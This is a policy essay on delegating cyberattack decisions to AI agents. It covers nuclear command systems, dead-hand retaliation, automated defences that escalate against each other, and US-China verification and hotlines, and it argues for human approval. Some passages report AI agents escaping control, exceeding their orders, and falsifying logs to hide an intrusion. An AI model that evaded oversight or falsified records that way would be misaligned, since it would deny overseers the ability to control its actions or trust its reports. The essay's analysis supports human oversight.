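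Finally, somebody must be able to stop the attack. Klare and Liang propose that autonomous weapons should shut down whenever they lose contact with their controllers. Applied to cyberattacks, this rule would prevent operations like Stuxnet and make others easier to detect. An expiry date would restrict operations less, because the agent would shut down after a day or a week without needing any contact. It would limit how long a mistake could last, but it would not help a president who learned after an hour that the agent was in the wrong network.

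## What is the case for letting machines decide?

Checking a target's connections, waiting for an officer's answer and shutting down agents that lose contact would all slow some attacks and make others fail. Supporters of delegation think a government in a fast conflict can't risk these delays and failures. They want machines to make decisions that people would make too slowly, couldn't make in large enough numbers, or couldn't make at all because the agent was out of contact or the leaders were dead. Few want a machine to choose whether to go to war.

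### Speed

Ichida (2026), in *The Reality of Japan's Active Cyber Defense*, lists the steps a government goes through before it can act on a serious cyberattack. Somebody detects and reports the attack, investigators recover the data, ministries interpret the law and draft options, and politicians choose one. Investigators now have to copy disks that hold terabytes instead of megabytes, and attackers hide behind other people's computers. Ichida also cites James McGhee, who argued in 2017 that American offensive operations may lose vital speed because the defence secretary or the president has to approve them, and that commanders therefore need delegated authority. On this view, if a government needs hours to respond to an attack that lasts seconds, its response will always come too late.

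Even for a defender, though, approval is often not the slowest step. *Securing Japan from Online Attacks*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a campaign of more than five years that the United States took more than two years to detect and respond to. Skipping a half-hour wait for an official's approval would have made no difference. A machine authorized to respond would also still have to identify the attacker, which is usually harder than choosing a response.

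The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid illustrates how much time a planned attack leaves for a decision. On 23 December, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers for several hours. They had entered the power companies' networks months earlier and used the time to learn how the companies ran the grid. In an operation lasting 180 days, half an hour for approval would take up about 0.012 per cent of the time, and a whole day would take up less than 1 per cent.

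AI weakens this reply by shortening the preparation. Half an hour for approval is about 3 per cent of the median time that GPT-6.2 Astra needed to take over the UK institute's hardest simulated network, and about 9 per cent of the fastest run. That is still a short delay for a decision that could black out a city, and an official can study the target while the agent is gaining access. Approval would become the slowest part only if a whole operation took minutes. Even then, a government could let the agent gain access and have it wait for a decision before doing any damage.

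Some opportunities in war last only minutes. An isolated enemy network might be reachable only while a technician connects a laptop to it, and a government would lose the chance if its officers could not approve an attack in that time. A commander can approve the attack beforehand if planners foresee the opportunity. If they don't, they probably know too little about the network to attack it responsibly when it might belong to a nuclear command system. Speed is a much stronger reason to let a machine decide when the target is an ordinary air-defence radar in the middle of a war, but Sisson's rule would not cover that radar unless it also served nuclear forces.

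### Scale

Another problem with relying on people is that skilled operators are scarce, and each can adapt only so many operations to changing conditions. Russia's experience in Ukraine illustrates this. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, cited by Just Security, found that Russian cyber operations became much less sophisticated within weeks of the 2022 invasion, after the Russians had used up their initial technical resources.

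AI agents could largely remove that limit. A single deployment might run many copies at once and do the work of a whole organisation. An attacker could release the agents against an entire sector, such as banks or energy companies, and let them work unsupervised. If a person had to approve every attack, attacks would be limited by the number of approvers instead of the number of operators. At half an hour each, a thousand approvals would take 500 hours, or about three working days for twenty officers who did nothing else.

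Three days is a serious delay in a war, so the argument has force for large numbers of ordinary military targets. It is much weaker for the targets in Sisson's proposal. A government would rarely have a good reason to attack a thousand pieces of another country's most important infrastructure in one week. If it wanted to, the decision would be important enough to justify three days of its officers' time. Automating these decisions can also multiply mistakes. A tired officer may misjudge one hospital's power supply, but a thousand copies of an agent with the same flaw may all make that mistake before anyone notices.

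A commander could avoid a thousand separate decisions by approving limits in advance. For example, if staff have studied forty military fuel depots, the commander could authorise agents to disable the pumps at any of them until Friday, but forbid the agents to touch the electricity supply. The agents would then choose the order, timing and technical steps. This loses little speed, and a person still decides what the agents may and may not attack.

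Letting agents attack targets that humans have chosen works only if the list is closed. If humans approve "depots like these" instead of forty specific depots, the agents choose the targets and might include a depot that fuels ambulances. An agent that finds a forty-first depot has to ask before attacking it, even if it matters more than all the others. The government will sometimes lose an opportunity as a result, but there should be few enough requests for someone to consider each one properly.

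### Agents that cannot call home

An AI agent inside an isolated network may be unable to ask a human for approval. The systems a military most wants to disable often have the fewest outside connections, and any message the agent sends home may reveal it to the defenders. Communication links may also fail during a war. A government that required constant contact with its agents would therefore be unable to attack many of its most valuable targets.

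This technology already exists in a simple form. Just Security describes small AI models that an attacker leaves on a victim's computers, where they make tactical decisions without outside guidance. Google's threat analysts have found early versions in use. Such a model appeals to spies because it can read the files on the spot and send home only the most valuable ones, instead of copying everything and risking discovery. A saboteur could give a similar model the power to decide when to do damage.

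Stuxnet also worked without contact, but its makers had fixed the target and the effect. A distinction in Depp and Scharre's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) helps explain why this matters. Someone who launches a nuclear missile has decided to carry out a nuclear strike, but someone who sends out a nuclear-armed drone that can return has not, because the drone may only be on patrol, as a warning or in case of a later order. What the drone does next depends on its communications link and its software. The US Army lost contact with a small drone in Arizona in 2017, and it flew more than 600 miles to Denver. In 2011 a secret American surveillance drone ended up in Iran after its operators lost contact. Depp and Scharre want the United States to rule out nuclear weapons on any uncrewed aircraft or submarine that can return.

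Fixed code that attacks one kind of machine is more like the missile. An AI agent waiting in a network with orders to act when it judges the time right is more like the drone, since whoever put it there has not yet decided to attack. A narrow order with an expiry date can make the agent more like the missile, but since the agent can't ask for help, it would have to do nothing whenever the facts differed from what the order assumed.

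Like Stuxnet, such an agent can't receive news, so it may still attack the day after a ceasefire. An earlier expiry date reduces this risk, but somebody has to replace the agent more often and may be caught doing so. During a war, a government could reasonably accept the risk for a few days to disable a military railway. It should not accept the risk for a nuclear command system, because a late attack could restart a crisis that leaders had just settled.

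### Retaliation without leaders

Some delegation is meant for when nobody is left to decide. One example is what Dubber and Lazar call a "cyber dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy kills a country's leaders or cuts the country off from the internet. They consider it dangerous, but the reasoning behind it is respectable. If an enemy hopes to escape retaliation by striking the leadership first, guaranteed retaliation removes the reason to try.

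The model for letting machines decide is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the Cold War. Once Soviet leaders activated it, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership and waited a set time for a signal. If none came, it passed launch authority to a fairly junior officer in a protected bunker. In 2011 Russian officials described Perimeter as ready for combat, and in 2018 they said that Russia had improved it.

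Perimeter was meant to let a Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning wait for better information, because retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and the leader died. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter nuclear attacks on Washington, according to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). Supporters point to hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles, which leave less time to react. Depp and Scharre would rather make American forces better able to survive a first strike, which would also let a president wait, without relying on an algorithm.

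Perimeter is a poor precedent for removing people, since it passed the last decision to a subordinate officer in the bunker, and only after a nuclear explosion and the loss of the leadership. A cyber dead hand would probably act on much weaker evidence of an attack. Countries lose their internet connections for many reasons, including accidents. Almost all of Syria went offline in November 2012, and Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, later said he had been told that the agency's hackers had caused it by mistake while trying to tap a router. An automatic system could have treated that outage as the start of a war.

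An enemy could also deceive the system. A third country that wanted two rivals to fight might only need to fool one side's dead hand into registering that side's leaders as dead. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that nobody could trust an AI with nuclear decisions if opponents could influence it by manipulating its data, and that researchers have found this very hard to prevent. It adds that there is no data from past nuclear wars to train a system on.

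A cyber dead hand also depends on hidden access, which a government can't reveal without losing it, so it could take revenge but wouldn't deter much. A line of succession seems better for most purposes. A country can name the minister or general who takes over if the leaders die, and that person can establish who attacked before responding. Retaliation against a power grid will usually do as much harm next week as tonight, provided the access survives.

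### An experiment with British MPs

Automation might still be useful for making threats. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detected the attack. Participants then judged how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon and whether Britain should join the attack anyway.

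The table shows what changed when the threat was automated.

| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12 percentage points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defying it, compared with 11% |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher | Slightly lower, but the difference could be chance |
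| 117 MPs, October 2024 | The same, about 39% | 9 percentage points lower |

For the second and third experiments, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, because it might have exaggerated the effect. That may explain why the second result was weaker. The MPs' answers are the most puzzling, because automation made them less willing to risk a launch even though they did not think it made one more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make it easier to explain to voters why Britain had backed down.

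This is moderately good evidence that automation can make a nuclear threat more effective, at least in theory. The effect was not overwhelming, since 42 to 47 per cent of citizens in the first experiment supported defying Putin in either version. Citizens also thought the automated system was more likely to launch by mistake, by about 13 percentage points, though the MPs did not. That fear may even help a government that wants to frighten an opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz consider such systems extremely dangerous and don't recommend them.

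The experiments tested nuclear threats, which differ from cyberattacks in two important ways. The participants knew that one nuclear weapon could destroy a city, whereas a threatened cyberattack might fail or do damage that engineers could repair in a day. They also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the automated system was switched on. Agencies would find it much harder to confirm that an AI agent was waiting in a power grid with orders to retaliate, and if they did, the grid's owners would probably remove the agent.

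### Competition

Rivalry gives governments a reason to let AI agents decide. If one side's agents act at once while the other's wait for an officer's approval, the side that waits may lose the ports, satellites or supply networks it needs. Both governments may fear this and let their agents decide, although both would be safer if neither did.

American policy has moved in this direction. *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to “Active” Cyber Defense* explains that the US military's idea of "persistent engagement" calls for staying in continuous contact with adversaries and blocking their attacks in networks the adversaries use. People find it hard to sustain this day and night, and the White House's 2026 cyber strategy promised AI agents for defence and disruption. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon, and Chinese military writers have long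 stressed the need to win control of information early in a war. But neither idea determines who should approve an attack. The Communist Party also has a strong tradition of controlling the Chinese armed forces centrally, which is a reason not to let software decide.

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game that gives some support to the fear of falling behind. On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played the American government in a fictional 2027 crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese operations played Beijing. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten areas, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and could win an area by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

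The Americans spread their defences widely. The agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport hubs, it attacked ports again, along with the software and companies that connect them to their customers. In its third move, it attacked the data planners use to decide what to ship. CSIS concludes that China could gain more from a few days of delay and confusion than from permanent damage, because Washington would be trying to mobilise.

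The agent succeeded by finding what the Americans had left exposed and concentrating its attacks there, but the game does not show that it needed authority to act alone. A Chinese general could have approved each of its three moves, and half an hour for approval is less than 1 per cent of a three-day disruption. The result therefore supports using AI to plan attacks and test defences more than letting it start attacks.

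Delegation also has little value if it starts a war nobody wanted. Suppose that letting agents decide would raise a government's chance of winning a dispute by 5 percentage points, and that an accidental war would do 1,000 times as much harm as winning would do good. Delegation would be worthwhile only if it raised the risk of that war by less than one in 20,000. To be reasonably confident that an agent's failure rate was that low, testers would need about 60,000 realistic trials without a serious failure. No armed force could run that many realistic trials of a Taiwan crisis, and the agents' behaviour in the incidents of 2026 gives little reason to expect such a low failure rate.

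The calculation changes once a war has begun, because an agent that attacks the wrong fuel depot can no longer start one. Delegation within agreed limits may then be sensible for conventional targets. For nuclear command systems, the calculation is about as bad as before, because a mistake could still lead to nuclear war. Just Security also attributes the rarity of serious escalation between rivals partly to the people in charge of operations, who could pause, redirect or abort them. A government that gave up that human control to keep pace with a rival would lose one of the things that had kept their competition fairly safe.

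### Three kinds of automated response

Automated response is the hardest case because a defender does not choose when the attack comes. The term covers very different actions, from blocking hostile traffic in the defender's own network to entering and disabling a server abroad or attacking the country that appears responsible.

| Response | What it can achieve | What can go wrong | Cost of waiting half an hour |
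|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking traffic at home | Keeps the attack from reaching its target | Cuts off legitimate users | Possibly severe |
| Disabling a server abroad | Stops the attacker from using that server | The server belongs to somebody innocent | Usually modest, if blocking works |
| Striking back | Punishes the attacker and may deter others | The victim retaliates against the wrong country | Almost none |

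Few people object to automatic blocking. Companies have used it for decades, and a mistake mostly harms the defender's own users, who can complain. A block that cut a hospital off from its records could do real damage, but the hospital's own country would be responsible and could lift the block.

In August 2014, Snowden told Wired magazine that the NSA was working on a programme called MonsterMind, which would search internet traffic for patterns that indicated a foreign cyberattack and block the attack from entering the United States. Programmes of that kind had existed for decades, according to the passage of the interview quoted in Schneier's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014), but MonsterMind was new in that it would also "fire back, with no human involvement".

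Snowden objected mainly that the system could easily hit the wrong target. SecurityWeek quotes his example, in which somebody in China makes an attack appear to come from Russia and the Americans shoot back at Russia. Attackers also often work through computers in uninvolved countries. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reported that the system risked starting a war by accident.

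It is uncertain how far the MonsterMind programme got, and there is no public evidence that the NSA ever put it into operation. Zetter (2014) noted that details were scant and wrote only that the system "could be used" for retaliatory strikes. The programme is therefore evidence that American officials took automatic retaliation seriously, but not that they adopted it.

The case for automatic retaliation has another weakness, which Snowden's critics and supporters paid less attention to. A defender can counterattack within seconds only if it already has access to the other country's systems. Ichida makes this point about Japan, which has not built such access and so can't retaliate quickly whatever its laws allow. To retaliate automatically against any of its rivals, a country would have to maintain hidden access to systems in all of them, and each discovery of that access could cause a crisis.

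Using the access also tends to reveal it. Ichida cites Timothy McKenzie's argument that a counterattack exposes the infrastructure and weaknesses it relies on, so the defender can't use them again. An enemy could exploit this by sending a low-effort, harmless attack to provoke an automatic response and learn where the defender had secret access. A person deciding whether to respond might suspect a trap and hold back.

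Punishment does not need to be fast. A government that waits a week to strike back has time to find out who attacked, and its rival will still know why it was punished. To stop an attack in progress, blocking it or disabling its source is more useful than blacking out a city. There seems to be hardly any case for automatic retaliation except when a country's leaders are dead.

### Disabling servers abroad

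Disabling an attacker's server is more defensible. A Japanese law that took effect on 1 October 2026 lets the police and the Self-Defence Forces, the country's military, enter servers and disable them before an attack does any damage. In serious and urgent cases, they could flood a server with requests until it stopped working, or take down the relay servers that attackers use to conceal themselves.

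The Japanese procedure relies on people. When the government learns of an attack or an imminent threat, officials discuss whether to act, if necessary in the National Security Council. An independent commission led by a former judge then gives final permission, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*. Specially designated police officers carry out the operation. The government also consults the foreign ministry about servers abroad, which matters because it believes 99 per cent of harmful traffic comes from overseas.

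If there is no time for this, the officers may act first and report afterwards. The exception is sensible as the law stands, because a trained person still makes the decision. But as AI makes attacks faster, more of them will leave no time. The exception could become the normal procedure, and the government might then want to replace the officers with software because they had become the slowest part. Ichida already worries that Japan is too slow. Its new cybersecurity office can coordinate the police and the military but can't command them, and somebody has to decide whether an incident is a crime or a threat to national security.

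A server's owner may not see any of this as defence. TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026) quotes a senior Japanese government figure who described the new powers as attacking first and compared them to the ability to strike enemy bases. Officials in Beijing will surely see the resemblance too.

The law is unsettled as well. Yamaguchi (2025), in *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*, a paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, accepts that some states would regard disabling a server on their territory as a violation of sovereignty. Japan might still justify it as a countermeasure against an unlawful act or as an emergency measure. Yamaguchi recommends that Japan prepare graduated plans for different kinds of attack, test its measures beforehand to keep their effects within the intended limits, and publish enough to defend its actions internationally.

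Such plans could save much of the time that supporters of automation want to save. Officials could decide in advance which kinds of server the police may disable in an emergency and how they must check who else uses the server. When an emergency came, software could prepare the evidence in seconds, and an officer would only have to decide whether the case fits the rules. This is the same compromise as approving limits for an attack in advance, except that defenders can't know beforehand which server they will need to disable, and that is a good reason to leave the final decision to a person.

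### Two defences that attack each other

Automated responses are most dangerous when two countries have them. Suppose the United States and China each let a defensive AI system disable foreign servers that attack military networks. Criminals take over a server at a Chinese university and use it to probe an American military supply network. The American system disables the server.

The university's server also carried maintenance data for a Chinese naval base. The Chinese system therefore registers an American attack on a military network and disables the American computers it came from. Those computers also help route supplies to US forces in Japan. The American system registers a second, more serious attack, this time apparently from the Chinese armed forces, and retaliates against the naval base. If the base also serves submarines with nuclear missiles, the exchange has reached China's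 nuclear forces without anyone in either government making a decision.

Both systems have correctly followed their instructions with the information they had, and the criminals may not know what they started. Suppose each response takes three seconds, the first disables one server, and each later response disables twice as many as the one before. The tenth response would disable 512 servers, bringing the total to 1,023 after 30 seconds. If the systems were programmed to disable only one server for each one they lost, the damage would grow much more slowly, but nothing would end the exchange.

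Something similar happened in financial markets in May 2010, when automated trading wiped roughly a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange automatically halted trading in one important contract for five seconds. This short pause was enough because it gave traders and their programs time to process what had happened. No equivalent authority can halt two opposing armed forces, so at least one of them has to build in the pause itself.

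A person at any point in the cycle could break it. If the American system needed an officer's approval before acting abroad, it would block the criminals' traffic in its own network and wait. The officer could look up whose server it was and contact the university or the Chinese authorities. The Chinese system would then have nothing to respond to. If only China required approval, a Chinese officer could stop the exchange one step later, but this would be harder because the American system would already have attacked a server that a naval base used. Requiring human approval therefore gives a country some protection from this kind of accident, even if its rival does not require it.

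Waiting for a person to approve action abroad gives the attack time to do more damage. Suppose the attack disables 100 computers a minute and automatic blocking stops nine-tenths of it. In a half-hour delay, the defender would lose 300 computers, compared with 3,000 without any defence. Acting abroad immediately would probably save fewer than 300, because disabling a foreign server often would not stop all the damage. A program like NotPetya does not need its makers' server once it is inside a network. But if the 300 computers ran a hospital's intensive care unit or a power station, people could die. The defender's best emergency measure would then usually be to disconnect its own systems, which it can safely automate if the hospital or power station can run for a while without outside connections.

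A government might decide that even a few minutes' wait for human approval is too long, and let software disable a server that belongs to a known criminal group and that staff have recently checked for other users. The permission should expire after a few days, since somebody else may start using the server. It should never cover a server in a military network, because acting without approval would save only a few minutes and the other side may be unable to tell whether the action is defensive or the start of a war.

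Sisson's wording would not settle this case, because her rule concerns who may "initiate" an attack. After the exchange between the two defensive systems, Washington and Beijing could each say that it had only responded to the other's attack. To cover automated defence, the rule would have to require a human decision for any cyberattack on the protected systems, including one that a government considers a response.

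## Could the United States and China keep and check such a rule?

Either government could probably keep a rule covering both first attacks and responses, since it would only have to control its own officers and software. Convincing the other government that it was keeping the rule would be much harder.

### What a victim can see

In his reply to Sisson, Kahl calls the difficulty of observing military AI a "double-distinguishability problem". Outsiders can't easily tell military software from civilian software, or a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. Inspectors could learn more by examining the software, but they would also learn its weaknesses, so neither side would want to allow it.

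Even full access to the software would not show whether a government was keeping a rule about human decisions. The same AI agent could stop a port's cranes on a general's orders one day and on its own the next. Only the second attack would break the rule, but both would look the same to the port company. The company might notice, as Anthropic did in 2025, that the intruder worked faster than any person could. It could then infer that a machine carried out the attack, but not whether a person had approved the target.

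Broader rules are easier to check. Under a total ban on cyberattacks against NC3, a victim would have to prove only that an attack took place and which country was responsible. Vish's red line against any presence in purely civilian systems would require even less proof, because the victim would not have to wait for damage. Attribution would still be difficult, but nobody would have to reconstruct a decision that foreign officials made in secret.

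### Evidence without inspectors

A government could start by publishing its procedure. The document would name the office that must approve an attack on the protected systems and describe what that office must consider, without revealing any targets. The other side could not be sure that officials followed the procedure. But a government that secretly used a different one would risk exposure, since secret procedures can leak, as PPD-20 did eight months after Obama signed it. That risk is probably greater for the United States than for China.

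After an incident, a government could also disclose its records. Suppose an American agent is found in a Chinese nuclear network, and Washington shows Beijing an order authorising the agent to disable one conventional radar link for six hours. The order would be embarrassing, but it would support the claim that the agent had exceeded its orders. The agent must have no access to such records, because it might falsify them. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

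China would suspect that the United States had written the order afterwards. To partly address this, each government could send the other a daily digital fingerprint of its approval records, a short code that reveals nothing about their contents but changes if anybody alters a single word. When the United States later disclosed the order and the rest of that day's file, China could compute the code and compare it with the one it had received. A match would prove that the order was written before the code was sent, but not that the file was complete. A government could leave its most secret attack out of the file. If an attack had no recorded approval, the other government could not tell whether a machine had launched it by mistake or a person had ordered it without writing the order down.

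Joint exercises could show whether the procedures work. Kahl suggests that the two countries exchange their principles and processes for testing military AI, but not the code, and notify each other of exercises that involve it. Sun suggests joint crisis simulations. American and Chinese officers could work through a fictional blackout and time how long each side takes to find out whether anybody ordered it. They would not need real secrets for this. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) already brings together unclassified material on cyber threats to nuclear command systems for Americans and Chinese to discuss. However, an exercise shows only that a government can follow its procedure, and officers who know that a rival is watching will take more care than usual.

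These measures would give each side some evidence, but far less than the inspections and satellite photographs that supported nuclear treaties. According to Udinmwen, the two governments have not said how anyone would monitor the understanding they reached at Shenzhen.

### When a trusted rule makes an intrusion more alarming

If both governments trusted the rule, it would change how they interpreted an intrusion. Suppose Chinese technicians find American software in a military network. Before any rule exists, they see a 60 per cent chance that it is there to spy, a 10 per cent chance that it is part of an ordered attack, and a 30 per cent chance that a machine has made an error. If the two countries then adopt a rule that Beijing trusts completely, its officials will exclude machine error, leaving only the other two explanations. The chance of an ordered attack rises to 10 out of 70, or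 about 14 per cent, although Washington has not become more hostile.

The table starts from 100 intrusions and varies what the rule achieves. All the numbers are invented.

| Effect of the rule | Spying | Ordered attacks | Machine errors | Chance that an intrusion is an ordered attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60 | 10 | 30 | 10% |
| Ends machine errors | 60 | 10 | 0 | 14% |
| Ends machine errors and halves ordered attacks | 60 | 5 | 0 | 8% |
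| Ends machine errors and halves spying | 30 | 10 | 0 | 25% |

Ending machine errors makes intrusions rarer but each one more alarming. Suppose the chance of overreacting to a harmless intrusion is proportional to how likely an attack seems. Without the rule there are 90 harmless intrusions, each seen as having a 10 per cent chance of being an attack. With it there are 60, each at about 14 per cent. Multiplying the number of intrusions by the perceived chance gives 9 without the rule and about 8.6 with it, so the total danger falls by only 5 per cent although harmless intrusions fall by a third. The danger could even rise. If Beijing put its nuclear forces on alert whenever the perceived chance of an attack passed 12 per cent, it would never do so without the rule but would do so for all 70 intrusions (60 harmless ones and 10 real attacks) with it.

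The third row is more encouraging. If requiring a senior official's approval also discouraged some deliberate attacks, intrusions would become rarer and less alarming. That is a good reason for the rule to name a high office instead of just "humans". The last row shows a risk of Acton's stricter proposal, which would require a head of government to approve even spying on nuclear command systems. This requirement would probably prevent many intrusions, but would make any that still occurred look much worse.

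The effect would be smaller in practice, because governments would not trust the rule completely and criminals could still lose control of their agents. But the worst case is an agent that escapes even though both sides believe in the rule. The country it attacked would then have the least reason to suspect an accident, and the country that lost control of it would urgently need a way to explain what had happened.

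### A hotline for AI incidents

Jiang proposed his military hotline for such cases. A government that did not yet know what had happened could use it to tell the other side it was investigating, before the other side treated the incident as a deliberate attack.

Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies doubts that the existing military hotline is much use in a crisis, according to The Straits Times. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, Chinese officials refused to take their American counterparts' calls. She also writes that low-ranking Chinese officers cannot take the initiative, and that nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

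The balloon incident may exaggerate the problem, because China was the accused party and had little to gain from answering. If a Chinese agent had escaped into an American warning network, Beijing would want to explain. But by Freeman's point about clearance, a duty officer in Beijing might still have to wait for permission. The two governments could agree on a few messages in advance, such as "we did not order this and are investigating", and authorise duty officers to send them at once. The Chinese leadership might not give junior officers even that much freedom.

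A hotline would also be too slow to interrupt two automated defences that attack each other within seconds. It could still help before people make the next decision, such as whether to put nuclear forces on alert.

A government that had ordered the attack could send the same message, so the caller should offer something that an attacker would not want to give up. It could tell the victim which computers the agent had entered and how to remove it. A government that had attacked on purpose would then lose the access it wanted, whereas one whose agent had escaped would lose much less. The offer is therefore better evidence than an apology, although a government that had already done the damage it wanted might make the same offer.

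AI creates a further problem because it can imitate an official's voice. Kahl suggests that both sides promise never to fake such communications and agree on ways to verify text and voice messages. Sun wants crisis channels to include technical ways to tell a genuine failure from a hostile act. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche calls a hotline a step in the right direction, but says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure.

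### The channel announced in September 2026

American and Chinese officials have discussed a channel of this kind since 2023. When Biden and Xi met that year in Woodside, California, Xi seemed serious about wanting one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At the Geneva talks in May 2024, however, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, partly blame the choice of delegates, since Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American administration.

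The Trump administration showed little interest until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng agreed in New York to set up a dialogue. Bessent described the American proposal as a notification mechanism for national security incidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. After Trump and Xi met later that week, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two statements, which differ mainly in what they call the technology.

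On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Reports from the Shenzhen meeting nine days later gave no sign that the channel had opened. The two governments have not publicly defined an "incident" or announced who will answer at each end.

This may not be the hotline Jiang wants. Bessent and He, the people in charge, are economic officials, and the dangers Bessent listed in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* were uncontrollable agents and non-state actors, including hackers. A channel for such cases would suit a repeat of the Hugging Face intrusion, but it might not reach the officers who would have to explain an agent's presence in a missile warning system. Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

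The channel also needs someone to report incidents to it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious cases. The two governments would then need technical staff to run the system and a threshold for when to notify each other. OpenAI took about a month to notify Australia after it discovered the intrusion into the health database, so reporting may well be the slowest part. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would need a similar duty to report, and they are less used to admitting mistakes to outsiders.

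In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They find that such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. Even the maritime talks stopped in August 2022, when China cancelled them over the US House speaker's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. A regular dialogue can therefore survive a dispute but may be unavailable while the dispute lasts.

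### How earlier agreements fared

In September 2015, Obama and Xi promised that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. They also created a high-level dialogue on cybercrime. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions into American firms around that time, though the decline had begun a year earlier. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Responsible Statecraft's *Risks are higher than ever for US-China cyber war* concludes that official talks of this kind have not led to substantial cooperation.

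The 2015 promise was easier to check than a rule about human decisions would be, because companies could count intrusions and see what the hackers took. It still did not last. One likely reason is that stolen designs are valuable, which gave Beijing a strong motive to resume the theft. An unauthorised attack on an American power grid would bring Beijing no such benefit.

India and Pakistan have done better with their agreement of 31 December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Every January since 1992, through several crises, they have exchanged lists of those facilities with their coordinates. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes how their conflict in May 2025 quickly escalated to Indian air strikes deep inside Pakistan, yet neither country is known to have attacked a listed facility.

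That agreement has no inspectors either. Each side chooses what to put on its list, and each has suspected the other of leaving things out. But an air strike on a reactor would be obvious, and the attacker might suffer from the fallout. The promise also covers every attack, whoever orders it. The United States and China are very unlikely to exchange lists of the cables that serve their nuclear forces, but they could list nuclear power stations and major hospitals without giving away many secrets. Such a list would not stop attacks by others. In 2019 malware turned up on an office computer at an Indian nuclear power plant, and security researchers linked it to North Korea, which has no part in the agreement.

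In June 2013 the United States and Russia set up communication links for cyber incidents. They connected their computer emergency teams, opened a direct line between senior cyber officials, and decided to report worrying incidents through the centres that already exchanged notices of missile tests. In October 2016 the Obama administration used one of these links to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. The message arrived, but the link could not ensure that either side would be honest. Russia denied involvement, and the release of stolen emails continued. This case tested the link only for delivering a warning. The links were also meant to help explain accidents, and no public case shows how well they would have done so.

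Vish recounts that in mid-2021 Biden threatened Russia with countermeasures if it kept sheltering criminals who lock up computers for ransom. Within months the invasion of Ukraine took priority, and by 2023 such attacks on American infrastructure had surged again without the response Biden had promised. Detecting a violation is therefore not enough to enforce a rule if the victim has more urgent business with the violator. Vish recommends penalties that are easy to turn on and off, such as stricter enforcement of existing import bans, and wants Washington to apply them whatever else is happening between the two countries.

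China and Russia also promised in 2015 not to carry out cyberattacks on each other. Security companies have since reported Chinese spying on Russian defence institutes. This may not violate the promise, but it suggests that trust is limited even between friendly governments.

### What the two governments want

The rule requires little of either government, since neither gains from losing control of its own weapons. In a RAND study cited by Responsible Statecraft, interviews with American and Chinese experts suggested that Beijing might be fairly open to an agreement that the two countries not launch cyberattacks on each other or on critical infrastructure. But neither group of experts knew whether it could trust the other side to comply.

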